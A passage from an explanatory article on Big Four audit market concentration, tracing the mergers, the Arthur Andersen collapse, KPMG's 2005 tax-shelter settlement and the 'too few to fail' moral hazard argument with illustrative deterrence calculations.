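# Big Four audit concentration and the limits on punishing audit firms

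## How company audits work and how eight large firms became five

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the world's four largest accounting networks, which audit nearly all of the largest listed companies. There were eight such firms until the late 1980s and five until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal indictment. If prosecutors or regulators punished one of the four for a serious offence with a penalty that closed it, large companies would have at most three auditors to choose from. "Too few to fail" is the claim that authorities will not risk closing a large audit firm for this reason. The claim is contested, and a similar question now arises about the few outside bodies that test AI models.

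### What an audit is and who pays for it

A company's own managers prepare its financial statements, which show what it owns, owes, earns and spends. In an audit, an outside accountant examines those statements. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes the aim as "reasonable assurance" that the statements are fair in all material respects under accepted accounting principles. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has not checked every transaction and does not guarantee that there is no fraud. A material error is one large enough to change an investor's decision.

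The auditor first works out where serious errors are most likely. Staff then test the company's internal controls, check samples of transactions, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and question management's estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid. Finally, the firm signs a report giving its opinion on the financial statements. A clean opinion means the firm found them fair. The firm can also qualify its opinion, declare the statements unreliable, or decline to give an opinion. Under the U.S. Code (2019), a second qualified reviewer must approve the report before the firm issues it, and the firm must keep its working papers for at least seven years.

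The United States has required public companies to have an independent accountant audit their financial statements since the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. British law also requires audits of private companies above a certain size. Britain and the European Union apply stricter audit rules to "public interest entities", a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers.

The company under audit pays for it. The company's board, usually through a committee of outside directors, picks the firm and agrees the fee, although the audit is largely for the benefit of investors and lenders. In *The Audit Industry*, a 2008 working paper for the American Antitrust Institute, Ascher calls this a basic conflict of interest. An auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client. According to research that GAO reviewed, the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation discourages auditors from giving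 in. The threat of punishment by regulators adds to this deterrent, but it adds much less if a large firm believes it will never face the heaviest penalties.

A listed company cannot go without an audit for long. The US deadline for annual reports has traditionally been 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends, depending on the company's size, and a report without a signed audit opinion does not satisfy the filing rules. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq treat a missing annual report as a breach of their listing standards. They give the company a limited time to correct the breach and can then remove its shares from trading. Loan agreements often require audited accounts, so a missing opinion can also put a company in default with its lenders. A replacement auditor must gather enough evidence to support its own opinion and cannot simply sign off on the previous firm's work.

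### The regulators and their powers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, is one of two bodies that discipline auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its Rule 102(e) allows it to censure accountants or bar them, temporarily or permanently, from practising before it. Grounds include improper professional conduct and wilful violation of the securities laws. Because audited statements go to the SEC, a firm barred from practising before it cannot audit listed companies. The SEC can also seek fines.

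Until 2002 the accounting profession largely regulated itself through a voluntary system under its own trade body, according to GAO. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of that year created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The SEC appoints its five members. The board registers and inspects audit firms, sets auditing standards and punishes violations. Only a registered firm may lawfully issue an audit report on a company that files with the SEC, so a firm that loses its registration can no longer audit those companies.

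The PCAOB's penalties depend on how culpable the firm was. For a single negligent violation, the U.S. Code allows the board to censure a firm, order extra training or fine it up to $2 million. To fine a firm up to $15 million per violation, restrict its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration, the board must find intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or repeated negligence. The SEC adjusts these statutory maximums upward for inflation. The board can also suspend or revoke the registration of a firm that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. An appeal to the SEC puts the penalty on hold unless the SEC orders otherwise.

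Losing registration is far more severe than the other penalties, because it ends a firm's work for listed companies. KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four in the United States, had revenue of $3.2 billion there in 2002, so a single $15 million fine would have cost it less than half of one percent of that year's revenue. Fines for several violations can add up to much more, and restrictions on a firm's activities can cost even more.

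The PCAOB's position has been unsettled. Budget legislation included proposals to dissolve the board, but Congress dropped them in 2025, The Trusted Professional reported. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, which CFO Dive reported was 9.4% below the previous year's. In November 2026 the board divided its enforcement staff into five units, including one for global network firms, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

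Britain's counterpart is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). It can reprimand a firm, fine it without a fixed upper limit, place conditions on its audit work, or bar it from legally required audits. Neither the FRC nor the two American bodies can bring criminal charges against an audit firm. In the United States, prosecutors, chiefly the Department of Justice, decide whether to bring charges, and the PCAOB can refer a case to them at the SEC's direction.

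### From the Big Eight to the Big Five

By Ascher's account, eight firms already held roughly 75 to 80 percent of American public company audits in the 1960s, long before the mergers. These "Big Eight" were Arthur Andersen, Arthur Young, Coopers & Lybrand, Deloitte Haskins & Sells, Ernst & Whinney, Peat Marwick Mitchell, Price Waterhouse and Touche Ross. For decades professional rules had kept them from advertising, soliciting each other's clients or bidding competitively. Those rules gave way after government agencies and individual accountants began to challenge them in court in the 1970s, and firms then had to charge competitive fees to keep their clients.

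Four mergers followed between 1987 and 1998. The ranks below, from GAO, are by US revenue at the time of each merger.

| Date | Merging firms | New firm | Large firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Peat Marwick Mitchell and KMG Main Hurdman (outside the Big Eight) | KPMG Peat Marwick | 8 |
| June 1989 | Ernst & Whinney (4th) and Arthur Young (6th) | Ernst & Young, now EY | 7 |
| August 1989 | Deloitte Haskins & Sells (7th) and Touche Ross (8th) | Deloitte & Touche | 6 |
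| 1998 | Coopers & Lybrand (5th) and Price Waterhouse (6th) | PricewaterhouseCoopers, now PwC | 5 |

The 1987 merger put pressure on the other large firms, though it did not reduce the number of large firms. KMG Main Hurdman was the American affiliate of a European firm whose extensive network none of the Big Eight could match, and the combined firm became the largest in the world. Six of the Big Eight explored mergers in 1989, including Andersen and Price Waterhouse, which abandoned their talks that September.

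Partners and officials of the firms gave GAO several reasons for merging. Their clients were expanding abroad and wanted an auditor with offices in the same countries, and a merger was the quickest way to add those offices. Ernst & Whinney had a network in the Pacific Rim, which Arthur Young lacked; Price Waterhouse was established in South America and Coopers & Lybrand in Europe. The firms also wanted expertise in particular industries. Ernst & Whinney specialised in healthcare, for example, and Arthur Young in technology.

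The firms also merged to spread the heavy cost of computer systems and new audit methods over more partners, since partnerships could not raise capital by selling shares. Consulting grew from an average of 11 percent of the large firms' revenue in 1975 to 45 percent in 1998, and the merger of Deloitte Haskins & Sells with Touche Ross combined a strong audit and tax practice with a strong consulting one. Some firms feared that if they fell behind in size, their foreign affiliates would leave for a bigger network.

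The firms gave this account years later, and firms that had merged to gain power over prices would have had little reason to admit it to a government agency. GAO did not test the account against the Justice Department's antitrust analysis of the mergers. The department had returned most of the firms' documents and regarded other documents as internal deliberations.

The count could have fallen to four before 2002. In 1997, shortly after Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand announced their merger, Ernst & Young and KPMG announced one too. American and European competition authorities opened reviews of both. Ernst & Young and KPMG withdrew in February 1998. They cited opposition from clients, among other reasons, but Ascher also points to a confidential letter in which the European competition commissioner, Karel Van Miert, found a strong likelihood that the deal would create or strengthen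 a dominant position. Two European competition commissioners reportedly regarded five firms as the minimum for adequate competition.

### Measuring concentration

Economists describe how far a few sellers dominate a market with two common measures. The four-firm share is the combined market share of the four largest sellers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes every seller into account: square each firm's percentage share, then add up the squares. In symbols, for firms with shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ,

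HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. The index is close to zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In such a market, American authorities presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points to the index is likely to increase market power.

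In a hypothetical market of six audit firms, the two smallest merge. Later, the firm with a 16 percent market share closes, and its clients divide equally among the remaining four.

| Stage | Shares (%) | Four-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six firms | 22, 20, 18, 16, 14, 10 | 76% | 1,760 |
| After the merger | 24, 22, 20, 18, 16 | 84% | 2,040 |
| After the closure | 28, 26, 24, 22 | 100% | 2,520 |

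The first HHI is 484 + 400 + 324 + 256 + 196 + 100 = 1,760, just under the threshold. The merger adds 280 points and raises the HHI above the threshold, so the authorities would presume harm. The closure adds 480 points, more than the merger, although no firm tried to gain market share. The final HHI of 2,520 is close to the 2,566 that GAO calculated for the United States after Andersen's fall.

A high HHI indicates that firms may be able to raise prices, but it does not prove that they do. It is also of limited use in judging how far an audit firm can be punished, because it measures concentration across the whole market and does not show which firms could accept a particular company's audit.

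### How independence rules shrink the choice

An auditor must be independent of its client both in fact and in appearance. Sarbanes-Oxley required the SEC to write rules on conflicts of interest, on the rotation of the partners who lead an audit, and on the services that an auditor may not sell to a client. The barred services include keeping the client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets and running its internal audit, because the firm would then be checking its own work. Financial ties can also compromise independence, which complicates matters for banks, since a bank may have lent money to an audit firm or its partners.

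The rules cover both the period of the financial statements and the months of the audit itself. A company therefore usually cannot end a barred consulting contract one week and appoint the consultant as auditor the next. The more widely a large company spreads its consulting work among the Big Four, the fewer of them it can hire as auditor at short notice.

Commercial rivalry can also rule out audit firms that independence rules would allow. When Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young merged in 1989, the new firm had both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as audit clients. According to Ascher, Coca-Cola feared for its secrets and made the firm drop PepsiCo, which had been with Arthur Young since 1965. Coca-Cola was the older client and paid higher fees.

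Suppose a large international bank wants to replace its auditor and believes that only the Big Four can do the work. Of the other three firms, one is installing the bank's accounting system, a service that auditors may not provide to companies they audit. Another audits the bank's closest competitor and declines to bid, which leaves one firm. GAO reached the same result with a hypothetical oil company, and thought it highly probable that the remaining firm would know how strong its position was. With the same three firms excluded, the bank would have had five candidates under the Big Eight and two under the Big Five.

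With a year's notice, the bank might have three candidates. It could end the software contract and wait until the consulting firm qualified as independent. It could offer the competitor's auditor a higher fee, or promise a separate team and strict confidentiality. It could also keep the incumbent for another year, unless a rotation rule forced a change, as British law does after at most twenty years. But if the incumbent shut down suddenly in the middle of the financial year, the bank would have one eligible firm and a filing deadline still to meet. If the one eligible firm were also the firm in trouble, the bank would have none.

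## The collapse of Arthur Andersen and the KPMG tax shelter agreement

At the start of 2002 Arthur Andersen audited about 2,300 public companies, 17 percent of the US total, but by the end of August it audited none. Three years later federal prosecutors had a criminal case against KPMG, one of the four large firms left, and settled it without seeking a conviction. Arguments about whether large audit firms have become too few to fail usually start from these two cases.

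### The Enron documents

Enron, a Houston energy company, was Andersen's largest client and bought both audits and consulting from the firm. In late August 2001, after newspapers reported financial improprieties at Enron, the SEC opened an informal inquiry. *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, by the law professor John Hasnas, traces what Andersen did next. On 10 October a partner, Michael Odom, encouraged members of the Enron audit team to follow the firm's document retention policy. Under that policy, staff kept only the papers that supported their audit work but were not to destroy anything related to threatened litigation. Two days later, Nancy Temple, one of Andersen's in-house lawyers, recommended another reminder.

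Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million on 16 October 2001. The SEC asked it for documents the next day, and Enron passed the request on to Andersen on 19 October. At the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002), Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson alleged that Andersen partners in Houston ordered staff on 23 October to destroy Enron documents immediately. He said staff hauled trunks of paper from Andersen's office in Enron's building to its main Houston office, where the shredder ran almost constantly. The destruction stopped after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, and Andersen admitted the shredding on 10 January 2002.

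In letters and rebuttals included in the course materials in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002), Andersen's lawyers argued that a few people, almost all in Houston, had destroyed the documents without senior management's knowledge. They said the firm still held about three million sheets of paper from the desks of its Enron staff. Prosecutors alleged that offices in Portland, Chicago and London had joined in. Andersen replied that one employee in Portland had deleted emails after a voicemail from Houston, and that the Portland partners had told everyone else to ignore the message.

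The dispute was relevant to whether the department should charge the whole partnership or only the people involved. The law did not require prosecutors to prove a firm-wide plot. The trial judge later told the jury that it could convict Andersen for the conduct of a single partner or employee acting within the scope of the job.

### The failed talks and the indictment

On 13 March 2002 Andersen's lawyers wrote to Michael Chertoff, head of the Justice Department's criminal division. Prosecutors had given the firm until nine o'clock the next morning to agree to plead guilty or face indictment. A grand jury had already returned an indictment on 7 March, but it was still under seal.

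The lawyers proposed a deferred prosecution agreement instead, in which prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the firm meets set conditions. Andersen would accept a special monitor and an SEC penalty aimed at its Houston office, dismiss everyone responsible for the shredding, and carry out reforms drawn up by former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. The lawyers warned that a prosecution could destroy the firm and put many of its 28,000 partners and employees out of work, although more than 99 percent of them had played no part. They said it would also endanger the clients' SEC filings, leave less money for people suing Andersen, and bring "further concentration in an already concentrated market". Prosecutors had therefore heard the too-few-to-fail argument before they announced the charge, though from a defendant with a strong interest in making it.

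The department unsealed the indictment on 14 March, charging Andersen with one count of obstruction of justice, which carried a maximum penalty of a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. Reporters asked Thompson whether the department had considered what would happen to Andersen's 2,300 clients and the financial markets if the firm disappeared. He said only that prosecutors had considered "a number of factors". He had earlier named the seriousness of the offence, how widespread it was, the firm's history and the need to deter others. He added that it would be unfortunate if any person or entity could claim to be "too big or too important" to indict.

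The SEC tried to keep the audits going. CNN Money (2002) reported that it would still accept Andersen's work if clients obtained assurances from the firm about quality control, including whether the same staff would stay on the audit. For a range of filings, the SEC let affected companies submit unaudited statements by the due date if audited ones followed within 60 days. SEC chairman Harvey Pitt predicted in the *Pitt Statement on Andersen Indictment* (2002) that any effects would be temporary.

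### Departures before the verdict

Clients had mostly stayed with Andersen through the winter. Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues (2008), in *Competition for Andersen's Clients*, counted fewer than 20 public companies that changed auditor in January and February combined. After the indictment, 20 to 40 left each week. The rate held fairly steady until the trial began on 7 May, then rose above 40 a week and peaked at 80 in the week after the trial opened. David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron audit, had pleaded guilty to obstruction on 9 April and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors.

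Andersen looked for a buyer. Deloitte, Ernst & Young and the smaller firm BDO Seidman each discussed taking over its American audit practice. The talks with Deloitte went furthest, around the time of the indictment, but all the talks fell through. According to press reports that Kohlbeck and colleagues cite, the firms would not risk inheriting Andersen's liabilities from Enron or from any other client that might fail.

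Andersen began selling itself in parts in April. Deloitte took most of the tax practice, about 2,000 people, including almost 200 partners. KPMG bought the consulting business, and the staffing company Robert Half bought the internal audit practice and renamed it Protiviti. The Big Four also bought 39 of the 65 offices that had served public companies, along with three industry teams from other offices. Ernst & Young and KPMG made most of these purchases. An office came with audit staff who knew the clients, and about 70 percent of the clients stayed with the purchaser.

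PwC bought no Andersen offices because it feared inheriting Andersen's legal troubles and had only recently finished combining its own two predecessor firms. An Ernst & Young partner denied to the Los Angeles Times that his firm had bought any either, saying it had only hired people (*Company Fading From Big 5 Picture*, 2002). The distinction mattered because Enron's creditors and investors were looking for a successor firm to sue.

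By the weekend of the verdict, in mid-June, Andersen had about 10,000 employees left in the United States. The newspaper used SEC filings and other public documents to trace 722 clients that had left and the fees they had paid.

| New auditor | Clients | Share of clients | Fees (millions) | Share of fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young | 189 | 26% | $300 | 23% |
| KPMG | 159 | 22% | $296 | 23% |
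| Deloitte | 140 | 19% | $333 | 26% |
| PwC | 121 | 17% | $215 | 17% |
| Other firms | 55 | 8% | $68 | 5% |
| Undecided | 58 | 8% | $80 | 6% |

About 92 percent of the clients that had chosen a new auditor went to one of the Big Four. Those that chose another firm were smaller on average, having paid about $1.2 million each, against $1.9 million for those that went to the Big Four. The total of 722 is probably too low. An Andersen spokesman said the firm was shrinking faster than the records showed, and Kohlbeck and colleagues put the number of public clients remaining on 1 July at only 100.

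Overseas, Andersen's practices were separate partnerships, and they found new homes of their own. Ernst & Young signed up 54 of the 83.

### The verdict and the bar on SEC practice

A Houston jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. The maximum fine was trivial for a firm with $4 billion in annual American revenue, but the conviction also exposed it to suspension under the SEC's Rule 102(e). The SEC has discretion over whether to bar a firm for misconduct, but a separate paragraph of the rule, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires it to suspend "forthwith" anyone convicted of a felony. The suspension begins when the court enters judgment, even if an appeal is pending. A suspended firm can apply for reinstatement, which the SEC may grant for good cause, but clients with filing deadlines could hardly wait for the decision.

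Andersen gave up its SEC practice before the suspension could take effect. The jury's verdict was not yet a judgment, and Andersen's managers said in a statement quoted by CFO (2002) that the court might enter one as early as 31 August. On the day of the verdict, the firm told the SEC that it would stop practising before the commission by that date (SEC, 2002). The SEC left its March relief in place so that clients could finish pending filings.

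Each state licensed Andersen separately. In Texas, the firm agreed to have its licence revoked and pay a $1,000 penalty while its motion to overturn the verdict was still pending, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Agreed Consent Order*. It chose to give up its licences in all 50 states by the end of August, which also ended its audits of private companies.

By then Andersen had fewer than 3,000 people in the United States. In the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting*, Arthur Bowman, the editor of an industry newsletter, said the transition to four large firms "actually has not been chaotic". His remark is some evidence against the warnings in Andersen's March letter, at least those about clients. However, the other firms were able to take over whole audit teams, and the SEC had relaxed its deadlines. On 16 October the court sentenced Andersen to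 the $500,000 fine.

### What the indictment caused

Andersen was in serious trouble before anyone charged it. Enron had dismissed it in January, and investors who had lost billions of dollars were suing it. After the verdict, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Firm to halt auditing of public companies* noted that Enron was not Andersen's first scandal. A court had already issued an injunction against the firm in a case over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company. Fear of civil claims discouraged rivals from rescuing Andersen, and that fear did not depend on a criminal charge.

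Even so, the jump in departures from fewer than 20 in two months to at least 20 a week is hard to explain without the indictment. Kohlbeck and colleagues, however, warn against reading too much into the dates, because many clients were in the middle of their annual audits early in the year, when changing auditors is very costly. A company with a December year-end normally had to file its annual report by about the end of March. Some clients that had already lost confidence in Andersen over Enron would therefore have waited until spring to leave, whether or not prosecutors brought a charge.

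The conviction explains much less of Andersen's collapse. Most of the American staff had left by the verdict, and the SEC's bar had not yet taken effect. Clients that left in March or April acted on what they expected to happen, or on what their investors might think of an audit report signed by Andersen.

Enron and the lawsuits probably left Andersen weak and without a buyer, and the indictment then probably turned a slow loss of clients into a rapid one. No one knows whether the firm could have survived without a charge. Its collapse also does not show that any large company will collapse if indicted, a belief Gabriel Markoff later disputed in a study of corporate convictions.

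### The Supreme Court's reversal

The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* on 31 May 2005. The statute made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade another person to withhold or destroy documents needed for an official proceeding. Under the trial judge's instructions, jurors could convict if someone at Andersen had meant to impede an investigation, even if that person honestly believed the conduct was lawful. The Supreme Court held that the persuader must have known the conduct was wrong and had a particular official proceeding in mind.

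The ruling concerned the jury instructions and did not declare Andersen innocent, but it exposed how narrow the case had been. At the time, Hasnas explains, shredding documents before a subpoena arrived was not itself obstruction, so prosecutors had to charge the firm with persuading its own staff to do it. Congress had closed this gap in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made the destruction itself a crime. Drawing on Andersen's post-trial motion, Hasnas adds that the jury seems to have convicted the firm for Temple's advice to Duncan to change a memo about an Enron press release, rather than for the shredding.

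Under Rule 102(e), the SEC must reinstate a suspended firm that applies after a court reverses its conviction. But Andersen had no practice left to reinstate, only about 200 people processing claims against the firm. A successful appeal can recover a fine but not clients and partners who have moved to other firms.

### KPMG's tax shelters

KPMG's offence was in its tax practice. From 1996 the firm designed and sold four shelters, known as FLIP, OPIS, BLIPS and SOS, to wealthy people who wanted tax losses of at least $10 million or $20 million. For example, if a client owed 20 percent tax on a $20 million gain from selling a business, a paper loss of $20 million would eliminate the $4 million bill. Clients paid KPMG, law firms and others a percentage of the desired loss.

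The losses were fictitious. In BLIPS, for example, the client supposedly took out a loan to make an investment. Prosecutors alleged that the loans were shams and that at least one bank never put up the money, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). KPMG and the law firms wrote opinion letters presenting the deals as genuine investments, and KPMG later admitted that the letters were fraudulent. It also admitted that its staff had not registered the shelters with the tax authorities, as the law required, and had tried to conceal them with false claims of attorney-client privilege. Prosecutors alleged that the firm's leaders had gone ahead despite warnings from their own tax experts that the shelters were close to frivolous.

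The shelters produced at least $11 billion in phony losses, which cost the government about $2.5 billion in tax. KPMG earned at least $115 million in fees, according to *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* (2005), which announced the settlement.

### The August 2005 agreement

On 29 August 2005 prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy to defraud the tax authorities and deferred the case until the end of 2006. The firm admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million:

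| Part of the payment | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|
| Civil fines for failing to register the shelters | $100 |
| Criminal fines, representing fees from the shelters | $128 |
| Restitution for tax the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG had held back documents | $228 |

The total equalled about a seventh of KPMG's American revenue in 2002 and less than a fifth of the tax evaded, although the clients owed that tax and the IRS was pursuing them separately. The IRS had already collected more than $3.7 billion from taxpayers in a settlement programme for a wider family of shelters that included BLIPS and SOS.

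KPMG also had to close two parts of its tax practice, one of which advised wealthy individuals. It could no longer sell ready-made tax products, and it accepted limits on fees not based on hourly rates. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, became the independent monitor for three years, and the IRS was then to monitor the tax practice for two years. If KPMG broke the agreement, prosecutors could revive the case and use its admission against it.

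These terms resembled the offer Andersen's lawyers had made in March 2002, which also included a monitor and a deferred charge instead of a conviction. Because a deferred charge is not a conviction, it did not trigger automatic suspension by the SEC, and KPMG kept auditing listed companies throughout. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the charge in January 2007 after prosecutors said the firm had complied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

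### Stated reasons and inferred motives

Gonzales said one reason for the settlement was that convicting an organisation "can affect innocent workers" and even the national economy, consequences that the department's principles took into account. He also spoke of a duty to "safeguard the competitive environment", but he did so in a general passage about honest business, so it is weak evidence that he was thinking about the supply of auditors. In his prepared remarks, he did not mention Andersen or the number of large firms left.

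Other officials took care to protect KPMG's audit business. The PCAOB said it remained confident in the firm's audits, and the SEC's chief accountant said the agreement concerned work outside the audit practice and required no action by the commission. The Justice Department kept KPMG as its own auditor. *8 Former Partners of KPMG Are Indicted* (New York Times, 2005) reports these statements and also quotes Gonzales as insisting that no company was too big to be prosecuted.

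Journalists and lawyers linked the settlement to Andersen's collapse. Rediff's *Tax fraud* (2005) attributed it to a wish to avoid job losses like Andersen's, but noted that officials had refrained from making that connection. Compliance Week described concerns among companies and regulators that an indictment would destroy KPMG and leave even fewer auditors to choose from. That motive is plausible, and it underlies the later moral hazard argument that large firms will take more risks if they expect leniency. But the public record contains other reasons for leniency. The crime did not involve KPMG's audits, and the firm had admitted it and promised to help convict its former partners.

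### The charges against individuals

Prosecutors had charged no individuals when they announced Andersen's indictment, but they charged nine on the day of the KPMG settlement: seven former partners (among them Jeffrey Stein, the former deputy chairman), a former senior tax manager and an outside lawyer. In October 2005 the Department of Justice added KPMG's former chief financial officer and other former partners to the indictment. By January 2007, 18 people were facing trial.

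The case against most of the defendants failed because of how prosecutors had treated KPMG. Under a January 2003 memorandum by Larry Thompson, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company were to weigh its cooperation, and they could count it against the company if it paid the legal fees of employees suspected of crimes. KPMG had usually paid such fees. Facing possible indictment, the firm limited what it would pay, made payment depend on cooperation with prosecutors, and stopped paying for employees once they were charged.

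In *United States v. Stein*, Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in 2006 that the government had unconstitutionally pressured KPMG to withhold the fees. He found that prosecutors had exploited the memorandum and the danger an indictment posed to a financial services firm, according to Senate testimony published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank critical of the department's policy. Because of that pressure, Kaplan treated KPMG's decision as the government's own. He held that it violated the defendants' right to counsel by depriving them of money they would otherwise have had for their defence. In July 2007 he threw out the charges against 13 former employees, CBS News reported in *Taking Stock Of Corporate Scandals*. He saw no lesser remedy that would restore the defence they had lost.

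KPMG evidently believed it could be indicted despite its importance. A lawyer for one of the former partners said the government had "held a gun to KPMG's head", and Kaplan's findings support at least part of the complaint. The threat of indictment led the firm to confess and pay $456 million, but the way prosecutors used it led to the dismissal of most of their cases against the people accused of running the scheme. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2008. Later that year, a jury convicted a former KPMG partner, the former senior tax manager and the outside lawyer, and acquitted a fourth defendant.

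## The case that the remaining firms cannot be credibly punished

A year after KPMG's settlement, the law professor Lawrence Cunningham argued in *Too Big to Fail* (2006) that sparing the firm might damage audits more than the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms had improved them. He described the danger as moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when they expect someone else to protect them from the consequences. A driver with full insurance, for example, has less reason to park carefully.

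### Cunningham's moral hazard argument

If another large firm closed, thousands of big companies would have only three large firms to choose from. Cunningham wrote that scholars could reasonably disagree about whether eight, five or four firms was best, but that hardly anyone could defend three.

Officials would therefore be tempted to save a failing firm. Investors might lose confidence in company accounts after its collapse, and its clients might not find new auditors quickly, although the collapse would not cut off credit as a run on a bank does. Cunningham thought fear of a stock market crash could then push the government to intervene. Officials had let Andersen fail despite similar worries, but he considered a fall from four firms to three much more serious than a fall from five to four. He concluded that auditors could rationally believe the government would not let another firm fail.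 KPMG had admitted crimes and avoided a conviction, which gave them another reason to believe this.

Auditors who hold this belief have less to fear from a scandal, so they may challenge their clients less. Cunningham argued that audits work best when managers expect a tough auditor and do not try to deceive one. Managers become bolder as auditors become more lenient. Even if the firm's leaders do not share the belief, a few people working on one audit could do enormous damage. Careless audits could also cancel out the gains from Sarbanes-Oxley, whose reforms included checks on companies' internal controls. Cunningham proposed compulsory insurance of financial statements, which he thought would make it possible for the government to let a firm fail.

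Cunningham worded the argument conditionally and had little direct evidence that auditors thought this way. He cited other academics, including James Cox of Duke University, who had told The Economist in 2004 that the Big Four were very likely too big to fail, but their opinions don't show what auditors believed.

Cunningham's evidence of careless auditing came mostly from the 1990s. Companies corrected their published accounts an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, but 150 times in 1999 and 156 times in 2000. He used the increase to show that auditors can influence the quality of their work. These figures can't be used to measure the effect of having only four firms, because at least five large firms were still competing and KPMG had not yet reached its settlement.

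He also wrongly suggested that auditors could take comfort from the dismissal of charges against all the individual defendants in the KPMG case. A jury later convicted three of them.

Auditors who expect leniency from prosecutors have another reason to be careful, because a private lawsuit could still close their firm and prosecutors cannot stop it. Cunningham relied on a statistical model by the law professor Eric Talley, who estimated how large a court award would have to be before a firm's partners chose to dissolve it. If that threshold was $500 million, five shareholder class actions against auditors gave a 2.2 percent chance that one of the four firms would soon close, and twenty gave a 23.2 percent chance. Talley warned that his thresholds were very speculative.

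### When closure is a credible threat

Suppose that closing a guilty firm brings the public a benefit *B*, which includes the warning to other firms. Let *C*(*n*) be the cost of closing it when *n* comparable firms remain. The threat of closure is credible only if

*B* > *C*(*n*)

The cost of closing a firm rises as *n* falls, because clients have fewer substitutes. In a hypothetical case, closing a firm brings a benefit of $2 billion and costs $0.5 billion if seven large firms remain, but $3 billion if only three do. The authorities would close the firm if seven remained but not if three did. Partners can make the same calculation before they break the law, so a prosecutor's promise to treat every firm alike may not deter them. A serious enough offence could still lead to closure, because the benefit of closure grows with the seriousness of the offence and could reach $3 billion or more.

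If the authorities rule out closure, they have to rely on lesser penalties such as fines. Let *g* be the firm's gain from an offence, *F* the amount it pays if caught, and *p* the probability that the authorities catch and punish it. A firm that considers only its average financial return will obey the law if

*pF* > *g*, or equivalently *p* > *g*/*F*

KPMG earned at least $115 million in fees from its tax shelters and paid $456 million after it was caught. On these figures, the firm would break even if its chance of being caught was 115/456, or about 25 percent. At 20 percent, it could expect to pay about $91 million and come out $24 million ahead. At 30 percent, it could expect to pay about $137 million and lose $22 million.

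A small risk of closure would change the result. Let *V* be what partners would lose if the firm closed, and *q* the chance that it would close if it were caught. The condition becomes *p*(*F* + *qV*) > *g*. If closure would cost KPMG's partners $2 billion, also a hypothetical figure, a 10 percent chance of closure would add $200 million to the expected penalty and lower the break-even probability from 25 percent to about 18 percent.

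The 25 percent figure depends on how KPMG's gain is measured. The IRS put KPMG's fees at $128 million rather than $115 million, which would raise the break-even probability to 28 percent. Counting only the profit left after KPMG paid its staff would lower it.

Restitution makes a bigger difference. It made up half of the $456 million, and a firm that sold the same shelters but handed over its documents promptly might not have owed it. That firm would have paid only the other $228 million, and its break-even probability would have been about 50 percent, so the fines alone were a much weaker deterrent than the full payment.

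The calculation also leaves out several consequences for KPMG, including the limits on its tax practice and the damage to its reputation. Fox News' *Eight Former KPMG Execs Indicted* reported that the firm still faced lawsuits from clients who had bought the shelters. Some partners faced prison, and that risk could deter partners even if the firm expected to profit. But the partners who decide to break the law may not pay most of the fine. KPMG settled nine years after it began selling the shelters, and by then some partners who had shared the fees could have left.

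### What the exit of a Big Four firm would cost its clients

The accounting scholar Joseph Gerakos and the economist Chad Syverson estimated part of the exit cost *C* in *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015). They calculated how much American listed companies would lose if one of the Big Four disappeared, inferring what companies value from the auditors they choose. A company that keeps an expensive auditor when a cheaper one is available presumably values something about the expensive one.

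The model gives every company five options: each of the Big Four, and all other audit firms combined. Company *i* gets a benefit *U* from hiring auditor *j*:

*U*ᵢⱼ = *δ*ⱼ − *α* ln(*p*ᵢⱼ) + *β*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

The term *δ* is the auditor's general appeal, and *p* is its fee (not the probability in the fine calculation). The coefficient *α* measures how much companies dislike higher fees. The term *βx* measures how well the auditor suits the company, given the company's size, industry, foreign sales and history with the auditor. The term *ε* covers everything the researchers could not observe. The company hires the auditor with the highest *U*, and the researchers chose the parameter values that best matched companies' actual choices.

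Companies disclose what they pay their own auditor but not what other auditors would have charged, so the researchers predicted the missing fees from those of similar companies. Good auditors may also charge more, which can make clients seem indifferent to price. To avoid this problem, the researchers used fee changes that followed Andersen's collapse, because these changes came from a loss of supply rather than a change in what clients wanted.

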